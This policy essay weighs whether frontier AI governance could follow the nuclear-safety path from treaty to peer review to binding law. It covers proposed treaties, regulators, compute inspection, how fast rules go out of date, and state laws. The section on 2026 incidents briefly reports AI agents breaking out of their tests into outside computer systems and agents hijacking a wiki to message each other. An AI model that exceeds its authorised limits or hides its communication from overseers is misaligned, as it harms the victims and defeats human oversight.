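The EU can no longer follow the nuclear sequence to binding law on frontier AI, because it already has such a law in the AI Act. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no comparable federal statute, and most other countries have no law on these models. These countries could still begin with general duties in a treaty, have other governments review how each country carries them out, and adopt enforceable law later.

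### The case for starting with general duties

Governments can agree on a duty before they know how to measure compliance with it. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) at a four-day conference, partly because its text let each state decide which "appropriate steps" to take. By contrast, ministers blocked the European Commission's more detailed proposals of 2003. Governments are at a similar stage with AI. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 Singapore proposed a framework convention, Türkiye a UN convention and Britain a set of global principles, while Germany and Singapore wanted compulsory testing and incident reporting. These governments might argue for years about how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but they could probably agree much sooner that somebody has to test for it.

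Peer review also lets officials get to know one another's work. European nuclear regulators had spent years comparing their rules before they wrote the ten principles of 2008, and the directive that ministers accepted a year later largely followed those principles. Regular peer review would give the staff of the new AI testing institutes a similar shared history, which they do not yet have.

Law can then follow once the duties are familiar. European governments accepted the EU court's role in nuclear safety in 2009, when the directive required little of them, and added a safety objective for the plants in 2014. Other nuclear rules also started small and expanded. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, its checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, covered only research reactors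 and small power reactors. They are now extensive and include intrusive inspections. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

The weakness of this argument is that governments may stop after the first step. The CNS is hardly stricter than it was in 1994, and only Europe has made its duties enforceable in court. Starting with a vague treaty makes sense if some institution is able and willing to go further.

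### Treaties that researchers have proposed

The proposal closest to the nuclear sequence is a framework convention, a treaty with broad initial duties that states make specific in later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who want the treaty to list its future protocols from the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have suggested nine protocols, on subjects that include global risks and the sharing of AI's benefits. Such a list would make it more embarrassing for governments to stop at the convention, although no timetable can force them to agree. The protocols would also be worldwide, like the Montreal Protocol on ozone, so they would not depend on a regional court.

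Scholefield and colleagues would start with much stricter duties. Under their "conditional" treaty, models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits during development. Government institutes would examine each model with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors checked the company's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to halt the model's development. No foreign body has comparable power over a reactor, even inside the EU. To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China, and they would have to accept from the start a degree of outside control that European governments have refused in nuclear safety for decades.

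A third group of researchers, led by Robert Trager, proposes certifying countries. An international organisation would check whether each country's AI regulation met common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The EU uses ICAO's aviation audits in much the same way to decide which airlines to ban. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. Trager's design suits AI because it would let governments penalise a country with weak rules without taking it to court, and most countries have no court in common.

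Belfield proposes an "IAEA for AI" that would monitor companies and data centres directly. It would grow in five stages: the national institutes would test models, cooperate more closely, agree on safeguards at summits, monitor compliance, and finally try out audits of data centres. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. This would give countries a strong incentive to regulate, but China might see it as a way of preserving an American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them attributes the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy to the same suspicion on the Soviet side.

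The IAEA also depends on the great powers to act on what it finds. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how the agency's inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it two years later. In AI, the two governments best placed to punish a breach also host the companies that most need inspecting.

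Regroup Playbook prefers the model of ICAO, which sets common standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Aviation also separates accident investigation from legal blame, so pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them. This is a more precise version of the CNS argument about candour, because regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

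Some proposals reject the premise, shared by all of these, that companies will go on building more capable models and governments should supervise them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, outlines a treaty that bans training runs above one threshold and requires American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve runs above a lower one. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan by more than two dozen researchers to replace the chips that can train models with chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. A peer review of how countries supervise the development of more capable models is of little use to someone who believes that nobody can yet build them safely, so the nuclear sequence is worth considering only for people who think that good supervision can make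 the risk acceptable.

### Regulators and standards

Nuclear regulators existed long before the CNS subjected them to review. In 1994 the countries with large nuclear industries had authorities that licensed and inspected plants, even if some, like Japan's, belonged to the wrong ministry. AI regulators are new, small or without legal powers. The Next Web put the European unit that would use the Commission's enforcement powers at 36 people in August 2026. Lawfare adds that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner, so the unit cannot easily hire help. Britain's AI Security Institute has more testing experience, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

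The US government has shown that it can restrict the deployment of frontier models without a statute. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 it in effect curbed deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. It acted case by case, however, so a foreign review team would have had no standing procedure to examine.

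A review held now would therefore find little to compare. A convention could still be useful if its first duty were to create a regulator with staff, money and legal powers, as Articles 7 and 8 of the CNS require. In Belfield's sketch, such a regulator would at first receive notice of large training runs, and might have to approve them as risks increase. It would also check companies' security, read usage reports from data centres, and eventually decide whether a high-risk model could go on the market.

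Technical standards also came before law in the nuclear case. The CNS drew on existing IAEA principles, and European regulators had agreed their reference levels before the first directive. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper, says AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities in the United States fall into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, but AI has no agreed test for when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed rules for what its developer must then do. The paper proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months. That deadline seems optimistic, since researchers still disagree about what existing test results mean.

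Without standards, a regulator or a judge would have to use limits that each company had chosen for itself. Belfield suggests that the institutes could create a standard without negotiating a treaty if they agreed on the best way to test for one danger and each applied that method in its own country. WENRA's members did much the same for reactors. For AI, standards would have to be developed before the convention, or at least alongside it, for the later steps to have any content.

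### Data centres, copies and a handful of companies

Nuclear power stations cannot move and their locations are well known, which is partly true of the data centres where companies train frontier models. An inspectorate could find these data centres and count their chips. Belfield calculates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as the biggest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

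A trained model is a file that someone can copy, steal or publish. Regroup Playbook argues that this makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible. Belfield proposes concentrating on the training run, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium enrichment. This works only while the most dangerous models need enormous facilities, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if engineers found ways to train with less computation or across many scattered sites. Inspection could cover training and the largest deployments, but it would do little about copies that criminals already have.

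The number of operators is less of a problem. Belfield expects that regulators will need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That is fewer than the firms that run Europe's reactors, and a single team could know all of them well.

Peer review would be less reciprocal than under the CNS, however, because so few companies in so few countries develop frontier AI. About thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, and a French regulator answers Swiss questions knowing that France can question Switzerland in return. If a hundred countries joined an AI convention, nearly all the questions about frontier developers would go to the United States and China, which would have few to ask in return. Those two governments would gain much less from the review than they gave, and the other members could offer little except access to their markets and warnings of incidents on their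 territory. Countries could also review one another's protection against attacks that use AI, which would give every member something to report, but that review would not cover the safety of the models.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Reactor accidents prompted each major step in nuclear safety law. Chernobyl led to two treaties within months and eventually to the CNS, and Fukushima led to the stress tests and the European safety objective. The nearest counterparts in AI are the incidents of 2026, in which agents built by leading American developers went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into outside organisations' computers.

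These incidents changed the debate quickly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to "pace the frontier", according to Nautilus. Almost two thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). In September the United States and China announced their incident channel, and on 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris.

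None of this created a legal duty. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the American–Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, with no enforcement or verification. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué on the Paris meeting included no timetable or sanctions. The AI Red Lines campaign had urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, and the Paris text falls far short of that. According to Nautilus, Washington and Beijing have both refused to slow AI through regulation.

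One reason may be that the damage was mild compared with that of a reactor accident. The reported harm was mostly to computer systems and data, and no government had to evacuate a city. People also disagree about what happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and compares the alarm with exaggerated fears about earlier technologies. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A regulator does not have to settle the question of volition, because a hospital that loses its records suffers the same harm either way.

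A more important difference is that outsiders can detect a nuclear accident more easily than an AI incident. Swedish instruments picked up the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The public learns of most AI incidents from the developer or the victim, often late. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* is about an episode in spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a disused wiki to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly.

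The incidents are therefore more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. They were serious enough to change how experts and some companies think, but not to overcome the resistance of the strongest governments. They have probably made notification duties achievable. A much worse incident might do more, but it could equally lead to a ban or a military response, and a gradual sequence of reviews would then look inadequate.

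### How quickly the rules would go out of date

Fifteen years passed between the adoption of the CNS in 1994 and the first directive in 2009. Governments had two more years to put the directive into national law, and it had no safety objective for the plants until 2014. Europe could move at this pace because reactors changed slowly. Many of the plants running in 2014 had already been running in 1994.

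The non-profit METR measures change in AI by the "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that METR's horizon for a stricter success rate of 80 per cent was doubling about every 4.2 months. If the figure is rounded to four months, nine doublings fit into the 36 months between two review meetings of the CNS:

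36 ÷ 4 = 9 doublings, and 2⁹ = 512.

If models could do one-hour tasks at the time of one meeting, their successors would be able to do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, by the next. Governments' reports would also be out of date by the time of the meeting. Governments had to submit their reports for the April 2026 nuclear meeting more than seven months in advance, and in that time the length of tasks that models can do would more than triple.

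This extrapolation is fragile. METR's estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) range from a doubling every 89 days since 2024 to one about every 196 days since 2019. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 50 and the faster one by about 5,000. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can check a horizon of 512 hours. The tasks are mostly in software and similar fields, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work. Extended to the fifteen years from convention to directive, the extrapolation would give 45 doublings, an implausible increase of 35 trillion times. The calculation shows only that a three-year cycle is long compared with the speed of the technology, which holds even at the slowest of these rates.

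Defenders of the sequence can reply that a duty to follow a process goes out of date more slowly than a technical limit. A computation threshold needs frequent updating. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise it at least once a year and another to do so as often as every couple of months. A duty to have an independent expert examine each model before release would mean the same in 2029 as in 2026. The nuclear directive consists largely of duties like this, and operators have had to apply it to new evidence without waiting for ministers to amend it.

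The reply is mostly right, but a process can become outdated too. An examination in 2029 that used the tests of 2026 would satisfy the wording but miss whatever had changed. The process may also come too late. Several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still testing their agents, so a duty to assess a model before release would not have prevented them.

A convention on AI would therefore need faster procedures than the CNS has. The parties could set the lasting duties in the treaty, let a technical body update the tests every few months, and review countries once a year or after a serious incident. The EU's Code of Practice shows that detailed rules can appear in less than a year once a law provides for them. Agreement among governments would be the slowest step, and neither careful wording nor a good code could speed it up much.

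### One duty, from convention to company

The duty to have a model independently assessed before deployment is a good test of the whole chain, because governments have already come close to accepting it. The table gives an illustrative wording of the duty for each level.

| Level | Draft wording | How it could lose its content |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each party shall take the appropriate steps to ensure that independent experts assess the severe risks of a frontier model before its deployment. | The government decides what is appropriate and who is independent |
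| Directive | Member states shall prohibit the deployment of a frontier model until a body independent of its developer has assessed the risks in the annex and reported to the national regulator. | A state copies the words but approves lenient assessors or starves its regulator of staff |
| National rule | The developer shall give an approved assessor full access to the model for 30 days. The regulator may forbid or restrict deployment in the light of the report. | The regulator never uses its power, or the developer presents a new model as an update |
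| Condition on a developer | Company A shall not deploy Model B, inside or outside the company, until the regulator has accepted in writing an assessment of the final version. | The assessor uses outdated tests, or the company alters the model afterwards |

The Paris signatories have shown how easily the first version can be weakened. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could cite that existing practice as a reason to keep refusing. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has no effect in countries whose authorities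 have done neither.

The directive would remove some of this discretion, because a court could easily establish whether a state had prohibited deployment without an assessment and whether it had approved any assessors. The remaining discretion would depend on how terms were defined. If "deployment" meant offering a model to customers, a company could run it internally for months, with access to the internet, before anyone else examined it. The developer could also choose and pay an assessor that hoped for more work, if "independent" meant only a separate legal entity. The draft also requires a report but does not specify what must happen if the findings are bad. Nuclear law has the same gap, since governments must invite a review of their regulators but need not follow its advice.

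National law would have to supply the consequence, so the third version lets the regulator forbid deployment. It also guarantees assessors more access than ordinary customers have, because they would miss a lot if they could only type questions into the model. But 30 days might be more than a small change needs and too short for a new kind of agent. Because companies release many versions of a model, lawmakers would also have to decide how large a change requires a new assessment. In the EU, legislators would probably have to amend the AI Act before a member state could adopt such a rule, because the Act generally stops member states from adding their own tests.

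Only the last version specifies a company, a model and a point in time. It is the easiest to check, because the regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the model the assessor examined and compare it with that of the model in use. However, it would have to be a condition of a licence, and the AI Act requires no licence for a frontier model. It also depends more than the other versions on the quality of the tests, because an AI assessor who finds no dangerous behaviour may have asked the wrong questions, whereas a nuclear inspector can see that a pump works.

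The wording becomes stricter at each level, as it did in nuclear safety, but a lower level without substance can make every level above it ineffective. A strict treaty would achieve nothing if the assessor's tests were three years old. Governments that wanted the duty to work would do well to start with the last row, find out what a useful assessment involves, and then write the treaty article around that.

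### A court, and developers outside its reach

When the Court of Justice enforces the nuclear directive, the reactor, its owner and its regulator are all in the country that lost the case. The court is also available for AI, but most of the developers are outside Europe. Europe has companies such as Mistral AI in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany, but the most capable models come from the United States and, increasingly, China. No other region has both a comparable court and a binding AI law. The main objection to the sequence is therefore that its last step works only in a region that does not produce the most capable models.

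Supporters of regional law answer that a foreign company must obey it to sell in the region. The threat of losing access made foreign shipowners repair their ships and persuades governments to take aviation audits seriously. It has also had some effect in AI. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows that a company in California will account for its agents' conduct to officials in Brussels. The Commission can fine such a company or keep its model off the European market without a treaty.

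But the threat only works on a company that wants to sell the model in Europe. A developer can launch it elsewhere first, offer Europeans a weaker version, or stay out of the European market if complying costs more than it expects to earn there. It can also keep its most powerful model for internal use. A model that isn't sold in Europe can still harm Europeans, for example if an agent running in an American data centre attacks a hospital in Lyon. In shipping, by contrast, the dangerous object has to enter the port, where an inspector can hold it.

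Europe's regulators also need information held abroad. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how officials depended on OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model before the Commission's powers took effect. They can now demand access, but a company cannot grant it if its own government forbids the export. The most sensitive tests create a similar problem between friendly countries. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept the results. European supervisors would then rely on an American institute that they have no right to review. The best reason for adding a peer review to the AI Act is that it would show supervisors how far to trust the institute.

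Market access can therefore give regional law considerable influence over the products foreign developers sell, but much less over how they build and test them. Only the governments that host the developers can inspect their premises or stop a training run. The incidents of 2026 suggest that development and testing need supervision at least as much as the finished product does.

### California and New York

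Two American states have turned voluntary promises into law without a convention or peer review. In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

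California's first attempt failed, as Europe's first nuclear proposals did. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The law that passed a year later mainly requires developers to publish and report information. They must describe how they use outside experts for independent assessment, but they do not have to use any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies of this size, although a prosecution could damage a company's reputation and expose its internal documents.

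OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so its courts can reach the people who build the models, which EU courts cannot easily do. If companies and legislators became used to the duties, the state could also make them stricter, as Europe did in 2014.

The route has a weakness that European law does not share, because Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which could be stronger or weaker. Several drafts of a federal law appeared in the summer of 2026. Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and around the same time as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that advanced models raise concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and autonomy. A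 company that expects regulation has good reasons to help write it, and the nuclear industry similarly came to support the 2009 directive.

The elections of November 2026 made a federal AI law more likely, but the main obstacle is still a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. An AI bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks is achievable. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need the votes of 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the party. Wiblin sees signs that narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, might get that many votes.

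A federal duty to report incidents would give the American government reliable information to pass to China through the two countries' new channel, and to any country whose computers an AI agent had attacked. It would also create an authority whose work foreign regulators could examine. Under the nuclear safety convention, the review of national authorities' work was possible only because those authorities already existed.
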